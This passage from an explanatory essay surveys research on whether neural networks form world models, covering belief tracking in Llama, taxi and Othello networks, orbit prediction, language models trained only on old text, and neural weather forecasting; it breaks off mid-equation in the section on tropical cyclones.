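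Prakash and colleagues studied the harder problem of how a model keeps track of what different people believe. Their stories follow a template in which Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that person had no way of knowing. They examined three models, the largest being Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The layer numbers below are for Llama 3 70B.

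Prakash and colleagues concluded that the model looks up the word "coffee" when it is needed, rather than carrying it forward from the story. The model labels each person, container and drink by order of appearance, and stores the labels for Carla and her container with the label for the second drink. When a question is about Carla and that container, the model uses their labels to look up "second drink", then uses "second drink" to look up "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback. Like the induction heads in the previous section, a lookback fetches something from earlier in the text, but it does so by matching two copies of the same label.

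The main experiment uses two stories. Carla comes second in the original, where the answer is "coffee", and first in the other, where the answer is "tea". The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied the activations at the last token before the answer from the "tea" run into the "coffee" run.

| Layer from which they copied the activations | Answer to the original story | What the copied activations must have contained |
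|---|---|---|
| After layer 56 | tea | The word itself |
| Layers 34 to 52 | beer | "First drink", which in the original story is beer |

The two-step account predicts the answer "beer". That answer is wrong for the original story and isn't the answer to the other one, so neither a copied word nor general confusion explains it easily.

In other stories, a sentence stated whether one character could see what the other was doing. When the researchers replaced the activations for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe", the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. So the model's output depended on both who had seen what and what was true. News readers often need the same distinction, for instance to judge whether a foreign minister had heard about the raid when he issued a statement.

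The stories were very simple, though, and the researchers analysed only 80 cases per experiment, all of which the model had answered correctly. The experiments explain how the model succeeds but give little evidence of how often it does. The model had to connect each drink with the right person and container, but because nobody in the stories refills a container, it never had to replace an old fact with a new one, which is where the Maduro answers went wrong.

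### Good directions and an impossible map

The best-known evidence on the critic's side comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers to predict the next direction in routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route gave the start and destination of a New York taxi ride, followed by directions such as "north, east, east".

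The networks gave directions between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training. At least 96% of their routes were possible, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Its next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

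They therefore tested two things that a real map guarantees. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same onward routes after both. If the routes lead to different intersections, it should allow onward routes from one that it rules out from the other. They also tried detours, replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns and checking whether it still reached the destination.

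| Routes in training | Probe reads the intersection | Treats two routes to one place alike | Reaches the destination, with a 10% chance of a random detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 50% | 100% |

When each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, the success rate of the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. A driver with a map would have little trouble with such a detour.

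The researchers also tried to draw the street map that the networks' directions implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets that ran in physically impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the networks' error rate, the map came out much closer to the real one, so the networks' mistakes were not just occasional random errors.

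The map they print in the main text comes from the network trained on random wandering. This network coped well with detours, reaching the destination 74% of the time even when each turn had a 75% chance of being a detour. So an incoherent map doesn't always make a network fragile. The test with two routes to one place is also strict. The researchers sampled 30 onward routes, and the network failed if it allowed even one of them after one approach but not after the other. A network with an independent 97.7% chance of getting each route right would pass only about half the tests.

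But the severity of the test can't explain why the networks trained on shortest routes did so badly when forced to take detours. A more plausible reason is that their training data contained only efficient routes, so a detour left them partway through a route unlike any training example. They had apparently learned what efficient routes look like without learning how the streets connect.

The same study tested two Othello networks, with very different results. When different openings led to the same board, the network trained on 20 million random games treated them alike in 98% of cases, while the one trained on roughly 110,000 championship games almost never did. With a 10% chance of a random move at each turn, the first network still produced legal games 97% of the time and the championship network only 5%. Li and colleagues had read the board from both, though less accurately from the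 championship network.

The championship network had far less data, so the kind of data may not be the whole explanation. In the taxi study, however, the network trained with simulated traffic did no better than the one trained on plain shortest routes, even though it had about ten times as many routes and far more weights. Variety seems to matter more than quantity here, as it did when networks learned to fit new functions from examples in the prompt. This is a problem for models that learn from journalism, because reporters don't cover events at random, and news text, like expert games, mostly follows familiar patterns.

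Vafa and colleagues also tested some language models on puzzles about which of three people sat in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, its judgements about further clues agreed in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result mainly shows that a model can solve a task perfectly without treating equivalent descriptions alike.

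### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead asked what a trained network learns most easily next. Every learning system has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations to others when many fit the data, such as the preference for 11 in the number puzzle. If training has given a network a model of how planets move, that model should shape how the network generalises from a few examples of something new about planets.

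Their inductive bias probe works like this in Othello:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all lists of moves leading to the same board share a label.
2. Train the network a little further on 100 of these lists with their labels.
3. Have it predict labels for other lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Two scores summarise the predictions. If m(x) is the network's prediction for a list x, they are

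same-board score: how often m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same board

different-board score: how often m(x) ≠ m(x′) when they lead to different boards

after rescaling, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that always predicted 1 would get a perfect same-board score without using the board at all. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method needs no access to the activations, and it doesn't depend on guessing how the network stores the board.

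For orbits, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of the planets. It was extremely accurate on systems it had not trained on. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between the sun and a planet is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Johannes Kepler had described the orbits accurately as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, so good predictions alone don't require the law.

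After further training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of systems and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them sensible. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

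Part of this test was unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but nobody could work out that mass from the planet's path, because it has almost no effect on an orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling the forces in our solar system so that the planet's mass no longer mattered, giving the network two true forces from each test system, and training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The networks still failed, so the unknown masses are probably not the main explanation.

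Othello networks also got mediocre scores on the inductive bias probe. The transformer had a same-board score of 0.70 and a different-board score of 0.62, no better than a network with no training on Othello. It tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that it had learned little more about the board than it needed to play legally.

But another result in the same paper supports the view that the network represents the board. When the researchers trained the transformer to identify which player had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that had not trained on Othello first. Its earlier training also made two other questions about the board easier. Random labels, unlike these questions, have no connection with what is on the board, so a network may represent the squares well and still generalise poorly from such labels.

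The study included a small test of three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and the models had to fill in the remaining force values. They mostly did badly, but the prompt labeled the values only as "outcomes", so the models had to guess the physical quantity as well as calculate it. *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, fairly objects that a network with 109 million weights may reveal little about models thousands of times larger. It also claims that the large models predicted the orbits accurately, but the study didn't test that.

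### Why the orbit network failed

About seven months later, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had built the orbit network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval as a token, which began as an unrelated list of random numbers. So before training, the network's representations of two neighbouring points were no more alike than those of points on opposite sides of the solar system.

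Training corrected this only partly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe on the released network, they recovered the broad layout of space but not the fine detail. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network needs to recover distances reliably to compute a force that depends on them.

In a simpler experiment with waves, they measured how the error in the network's layout of space depended on the number of training tokens, D, and the number of intervals, V. It was roughly

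0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the layout equally good. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network plain coordinates. They also added noise to the positions during training, so that small errors would not build up when the network predicted many steps ahead.

These changes produced a network that followed Kepler. It fitted an ellipse to the whole path so far and continued the curve. Getting to Newton required one more change, which was to restrict attention to the last few positions. For short time steps, physics gives

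next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The only unknown on the right is the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network given only the last few positions can't fit a whole ellipse, so it has to compute something like the force. Liu and colleagues report that the activations of such a network contained representations of the Newtonian force.

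These results show that transformers can learn such a law from paths alone, but they are much weaker evidence that a transformer will find one unaided. Liu and colleagues already knew the law and chose a window of past data that suited it. Nobody could tell a system studying something unexplained how much of the past to ignore. The simulated planets also all moved around the same fixed sun, so masses never varied. The results also show that two networks can both predict well when one represents only the curve and the other represents a version of its cause.

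### Coherent models and local rules

The Othello network seems to find legal moves in two ways at once, using both a shortcut and its model of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so a shortcut can work. Yet editing the network's model of the board still changed its predicted moves in these positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

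Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, as evidence that the network uses many rules of thumb and has no coherent world model. One such rule might record that D4 has changed hands only when a player who already holds E4 has just moved to C4 and the opponent has a disc on D4, between them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) concludes instead from training on Othello that language models can internalise the rules of a complex system and do not merely memorise patterns.

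These views conflict less than they appear to. Hundreds of narrow rules could together produce the right board in nearly every game, and the network trained on random games did treat different routes to the same board alike 98% of the time. A pocket calculator is also made of simple local parts, yet it can add. But the rules need to agree with one another in unusual situations too. In the taxi networks they often did not, because what the network allowed at an intersection depended on the route taken to reach it.

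Coherence in this sense means that the same situation should lead to the same answers however the evidence was presented, and that a change in one fact should change every answer that depends on it. For the Maduro raid, researchers could give a model the same reports reordered or reworded, and its account of who governs Venezuela should stay the same. They could also try to edit the activations that record who is holding Maduro, then check the model's answers about decrees, embassies and the army as well as his location. The intervention by Prakash and colleagues changed the answer to one question about one drink, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the model's picture would have changed to match.

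## Models trained only on old text

The Othello and taxi networks learned small artificial worlds. Researchers can test a network on real history by training it only on text from before a chosen date, then comparing its predictions about later years with what happened.

This test doesn't work on a chatbot trained on today's web, because its weights already contain the answers. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a modern language model had to pick which of two rival theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's aether theory, had reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the names were visible and in 48% when they were disguised, about the 50% expected from guessing. Recall is the most likely explanation for most of the difference, although the test used only five episodes and disguising the names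 may also have made the problem harder to understand.

### Old weights and newer text

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, summarises two early studies of how models perform on text newer than their training data. In 2021 Lazaridou and colleagues showed that language models get worse on such text, and that making them larger alone does not fix this. In 2022 Luu and colleagues measured the same problem on eight tasks and found that further training on newer text recovered only part of the lost performance. A model that predicts an article word by word has the earlier part of the article in its context, but this small amount of new information evidently did not make up for weights trained on older text.

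Finance researchers have since built series of models with a different training cutoff for each year. ChronoGPT has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT consists of twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. An ordinary model asked to predict share prices in 2008 has already trained on accounts of the crash, but a model with a 2007 cutoff has not.

A vintage language model has a much earlier training cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest one they know of. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models from a team of economic historians. *Lüshi-1840* (Alex Liu, 2026) presents a vintage model for classical Chinese.

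| Model | Parameters (roughly, the number of weights) | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters of Chinese, meant to predate 1840 |
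| Wieszcz-XIX | Up to 349 million | 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 |

### Measuring surprise

Surprisal measures how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gives a token probability p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10. Different models split text into tokens differently, so researchers add up the surprisal of all the tokens and divide by the text's length in bytes to make the scores comparable. In plain English text, each letter or space takes one byte.

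bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ pᵢ over all tokens) / (number of bytes)

Suppose a model assigns the two words of "peace conference" probabilities of 1/64 and 1/4. Encoding them takes 6 + 2 = 8 bits for 16 bytes of text, or 0.5 bits per byte. If the model assigns the words of "atomic bomb" probabilities of 1/4,096 and 1/1,024, encoding them takes 12 + 10 = 22 bits for 11 bytes, or 2 bits per byte. Even an extra 0.2 bits per byte makes a 100-byte sentence about a million times less probable.

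Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". Surprisal increased after the 1930 cutoff, most of all for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues took descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured their surprisal under three models trained only on old text, including TypewriterLM. Surprisal began to rise around each model's training cutoff and remained higher afterwards. For a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed flat and fell slightly for recent events, so the later descriptions were not inherently harder to predict. However, the text they scored included the year of each event. A number such as 1987 is rare in old books and may raise surprisal regardless of what happened that year.

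The levelling off in talkie's results is odd if surprisal measures foresight, because the events of 2005 should be harder to foresee from 1930 than those of 1965. Perhaps the model's foresight ran out within thirty years. It seems more likely that unfamiliar words caused much of the increase, since a new word adds roughly the same surprisal whether it entered the language in 1950 or 2000.

### New words and missing records

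To measure the effect of vocabulary directly, Kocur placed fourteen terms from before 1919 and fourteen later ones in sentences written in the style of the period. His largest Polish model needed 0.89 bits per byte for the older terms and 3.95 for the later ones. Two modern Polish models needed slightly fewer bits per byte for the later terms than for the older ones.

The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte on his model, less than the average for the older terms, because "second", "world" and "war" were all ordinary words in 1900. The abbreviation NKWD, for Stalin's secret police, scored 8.17. These scores reflect how familiar the words were and are almost no help in judging whether the model could have anticipated the war.

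Style has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for an everyday scene. They kept only fairly timeless scenes, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in older prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. After the rewrite, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Modern models have the same problem on *Chronologic*, a benchmark of historical writing, where they can score below chance when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to long answers. This is probably because the models give higher probabilities to answers in modern prose than to authentic ones (*Chronologic*, 2026).

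A better test of foresight would compare sentences made of the same words. If a model with a 1930 cutoff gave "Germany invaded Poland in 1939" a higher probability than "Poland invaded Germany in 1939", unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain the difference.

Liu's controls for Lüshi-1840 show a further difficulty. He measured surprisal on a history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that narrates events year by year from 1645 to 1911. To adjust for passage difficulty, he divided each model's surprisal by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. Lüshi-1840's ratio was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, a 1.38-fold increase. He then calculated the same increase for other models.

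| Model | Relative surprisal after 1840 ÷ relative surprisal up to 1820 |
|---|---|
| Four modern general-purpose models | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.38 |
| Small model on the same pre-1840 text | 1.33 |
| The same small model with later court records and books added | 1.16 |
| Small model without any books labelled Qing | 1.09 |
| Older model whose training data included the test history | 1.09 |

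The last row gives the most reason to doubt that such a curve can reveal a model's cutoff. That model had trained on the test text, yet its relative surprisal still rose after 1840. Another model, SikuGPT2, has no known cutoff because its developers started from a network that had trained on modern Chinese. But its curve had much the same shape as Lüshi-1840's, with a smaller rise that began in the 1820s.

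Lüshi-1840's relative surprisal rose after a low in the 1770s and began rising faster in the 1820s, well before the intended cutoff. The court chronicles that supplied most of its text on the Qing stop in 1820. Liu confirmed that such records matter by adding later ones, along with some later books, to the small model's training data, which grew by only 2.7%. The two versions of the model differed by no more than about 2% in every decade up to the 1810s, then by 7% in the 1820s and by 10 to 20% from the 1840s on.

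The small model without Qing books had 17% higher surprisal on text from after 1840 than the one trained on text up to 1840, although neither had any records of those years. Familiarity with Qing official prose must account for some of the difference. Rising surprisal is therefore decent evidence that a model lacks the records of a period, especially when compared with a matched model that has them. It doesn't show how much of the period a better model could have predicted from the same books.

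### What they write about the future

When asked whether a second world war was coming, the language model talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie also named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. Both views were common in 1930, so neither answer is good evidence for or against foresight. Talkie also predicted that steamships in 2026 would take ten days to travel from London to New York. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five, so the model seems to have based this prediction on older books.

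Vintage models also tend to replace things missing from their training data with the nearest thing in it. When Kocur gave his largest model the start of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it continued with the year 1896 and a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) report that a model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875 explained a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". They think such inventions can help historians study how people of the time thought.

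Like ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro raid, these answers give old information in place of a new event, with no sign that anything is missing. The comparison is slightly unfair because Kocur's model was trained only to continue text and had no reports of the event in its context.

### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues tested talkie and smaller vintage models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each problem and solved it if at least one program was correct.

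The vintage models did far worse at programming than modern models with the same design, which had trained on web text that includes code. The vintage models' results improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

In the developers' favourite success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because the model had 100 attempts and could have succeeded by luck. A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve the problem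 at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time, and swapping plus for minus is one of the more obvious changes to try.

These programs are still evidence against the strictest version of the recombination claim, since the pre-1931 training text contains no Python to recombine. But they differ little from the examples in the prompt, and the gap between the vintage and modern models shows how much training on code matters.

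On tests of general knowledge, talkie also did worse than its modern twin, a model with the same design and amount of training computation. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

### Leaks, scanning errors and small libraries

A vintage model is free of contamination from modern tests only if its training data stops at the cutoff. Talkie's training data was filtered for anachronisms, but the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. It also had some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a journal that the catalogue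 had dated by the year of its first volume.

Liu's first attempt had worse errors. His program dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, shares his surname with a sixth-century dynasty, so the program assigned his collected works to that dynasty. The resulting library contained little from after 1644 but had twentieth-century material scattered through it. Even after a thorough repair, Liu found at least four books that probably date from after 1840.

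Asking a model about events after its cutoff detects only some leaks of later text into its training data. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and some correct extra detail for 34.5% of events from before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. For later events, the figure was at most 0.1%. That low figure is only limited evidence against leaks, because a model that recalls so little of its intended training text will usually fail to recall a leaked article too.

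Conversational training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during training, and afterward an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like a modern website. Talkie's chat answers are therefore weaker evidence about 1930 than its surprisal scores, which don't depend on conversation.

The models are also not very capable. On the original HellaSwag test, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. This is partly because the training text comes from scanned pages. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventionally scanned text performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The developers think they can collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model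 about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Could a model rediscover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether talkie could arrive at other later ideas, including those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Success would be strong evidence against the claim that networks only recombine their training data, provided that no text from after the cutoff had leaked into that data.

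*The Extrapolation Problem*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, predicted that GPT models would be "forever incapable" of producing schematics for a transistor from data up to 1930, and accepted that a single success would prove the prediction wrong. However, a model might succeed by copying an existing design, because Julius Lilienfeld received an American patent for an early form of the transistor in January 1930 and talkie's training data includes patents.

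Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines an AI in ancient Greece that has all human knowledge up to then. Asked how to land on the moon, it would reply that the moon is a god. But the philosopher Anaxagoras had already argued that the moon was made of earth, so Greek texts would have given the AI both views. No Greek could have explained how to land there either, so the fair comparison is with a person who had access to the same texts.

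The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises a more careful argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Networks learn from errors in their predictions, but when Einstein developed general relativity, Newton's theory had almost no known errors. The exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained with a hidden planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system built to reduce error would also have added a planet. Einstein instead imagined how it would feel to fall freely, which Zahavy thinks requires something like a body. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

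Zahavy's account of the data is fair, but a conflict between two theories can also show that something is wrong. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. Einstein was trying to resolve that conflict, and the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff could include both theories. Whether the model would use the conflict to rethink space and time is an open question.

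In the most direct attempt so far, a project called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model, on 22 billion tokens of text meant to predate 1900, and then on physics texts. He also used reinforcement learning to train it to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect contradict the physics of its time. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one intermediate version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation. A related model, *GPT-1905*, has a cutoff just before special relativity.

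A score like that is hard to count as rediscovery, because the person who chose the observations already knew which ones had overturned classical physics. A physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from hundreds of other puzzles. The standard version of GPT-1900 also had some data from after 1900, according to the card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, and Hla trained a separate version without it. Berecki's short Croatian news item, *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, reports that such attempts to reach relativity and quantum physics have failed.

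GPT-1900's failure to discover relativity is weak evidence for the sceptics, because a model this weak was never likely to discover it. GPT-1900 scored 32% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a description of an everyday activity such as cooking. Guessing among the four endings gives 25%.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested a version of the test that avoids this problem. Researchers would take a current model and a discovery made after its training cutoff, and see whether the model starts to generate the right questions. The Erdős benchmark is already a similar test for mathematics, although a person has stated the question in advance. In physics or biology, researchers would need a discovery that surprised the experts, and they would have to run the test before accounts of the discovery entered the next model's training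 data.

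## Weather forecasting: networks fed with today's measurements

Vintage language models and weather networks both have old weights. In most tests, the language models have no news in their context, but a weather network starts each forecast from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. If a neural network could only describe its training data, a weather network's forecasts would be little more accurate than the averages for the time of year.

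### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

A traditional forecast comes from a physics-based model, a program that uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. A weather network also predicts these changes, but with weights learned from past weather. Most of these networks train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made it by fitting a physics-based model to decades of observations.

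ECMWF also has its own network, AIFS, which Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. Its input is the temperature, wind, humidity and other conditions at points all over the globe, at the surface and at 13 levels above it, both now and six hours ago. Its output is the same set of conditions six hours from now:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), x(t − 6 hours))

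Here x is the state of the atmosphere and M is the network. Software then feeds the output back into the network as if it were the current weather, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

Training on weather from 1979 to 2022 reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the actual conditions six hours later. The network then trains on longer forecasts of up to 72 hours, which start from its own outputs. The weights stay fixed in use, like the gain of the temperature filter.

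The network can't be looking up the most similar day in its records and repeating what followed. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that finding two closely matching states of the atmosphere over the Northern Hemisphere would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The network may still be recombining smaller patterns, such as a storm from one year and a ridge of high pressure from another, but if so, it recombines them well enough to forecast weather that has never happened before.

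Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was one of the networks that first made meteorologists take neural-network forecasting seriously. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) lists it among several networks whose forecasts matched or beat those of physics-based models. GraphCast is now mostly of historical interest. ECMWF ran it as an experiment but stopped in May 2026, when it upgraded its own network.

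AIFS went into regular operation on 25 February 2025, and ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures. Moldovan and colleagues tested it on 2023, a year outside its training data. Its forecasts for several days ahead were 12 to 24 hours better than ECMWF's physics-based ones, so its six-day forecast was about as good as a physics-based forecast for five to five and a half days ahead. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports errors 5 to 15% lower for most variables at that range.

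ECMWF still runs its physics-based model. On 12 May 2026, it put a second version of AIFS into operation alongside an upgraded physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). An ensemble version of AIFS, which went live in July 2025, produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. At launch, its grid points were 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble, which ECMWF (2025) called indispensable for fine detail.

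### The physics in the starting point

A critic can object that AIFS doesn't work directly from measurements. Its estimate of the current atmosphere comes from data assimilation, in which a physics-based model makes a short forecast and a program corrects it with the latest observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations. Large parts of the atmosphere have no instruments in them, so the physics-based model fills the gaps. On this view, AIFS only forecasts from current conditions that the physics-based model has already worked out.

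AIFS does depend heavily on this starting point. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that when ECMWF changed its physics-based system, the characteristics of the starting data changed too, and the old version of AIFS made errors up to 20% larger in temperatures near the ground. The atmosphere was no different, so this distribution shift came entirely from how the input was prepared. Further training on about five months of the new data restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

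The objection is right about where the estimate of current weather comes from, but that doesn't explain the accuracy of the forecasts. ECMWF's physics-based model starts from the same kind of estimate, yet AIFS makes smaller errors several days ahead, so the difference must come from what the network does with the estimate.

Networks that need no physics-based estimate of the current atmosphere would answer the objection completely. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the first networks to forecast directly from observations have begun to appear. ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP, for example, trains on observations alone and starts its forecasts from them. A network can therefore estimate the state of the atmosphere from raw measurements, but ECMWF's daily forecasts still start from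 the physics-based estimate.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Most weather resembles earlier weather, so good average scores are weak evidence that a model can forecast unprecedented events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made strong storms unprecedented by removing them from the training data. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. The researchers deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data.

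They trained FourCastNet, an early weather network, five times on the remaining data and five times on each of four other versions of the record, with different random starting weights each time. Then they tested all 25 networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5.

| Training data | Forecasts of the 20 strongest storms |
|---|---|
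| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed throughout the tropics | Strengthening slows near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely falls below 980 |
| Strong storms removed from the Western Pacific only | Storms there still strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from the North Atlantic only | Storms there still strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

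The random removal rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. When a forecast started from a storm whose pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts kept the pressure above 980 hPa for five days, while nearly all those from networks trained on all the data went below 970 hPa. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

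The networks trained without strong storms did as well as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the problem.

The cut may have made the task harder than forecasting a real record-breaking storm. Sun and colleagues also had to delete the two six-hour steps before each storm passed 988 hPa. Every tropical storm that came close to the threshold in the remaining data therefore stopped there or weakened, and a network that learned this data perfectly would predict that storms stall. However, the two networks trained with strong storms removed from only one ocean had the same gap for that ocean, and strong storms elsewhere were enough to overcome it.

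This transfer between oceans is the study's best evidence that the networks learned something general. The transfer was incomplete, because the network trained without strong Western Pacific storms matched the fully trained one on only 3 of 13 storms there. But the network evidently did not store storms by location. It did not simply group them by pressure either, because its training data still contained winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, and these didn't help with tropical cyclones. Winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water releases.

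Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a law that ties a cyclone's winds to its pressure:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

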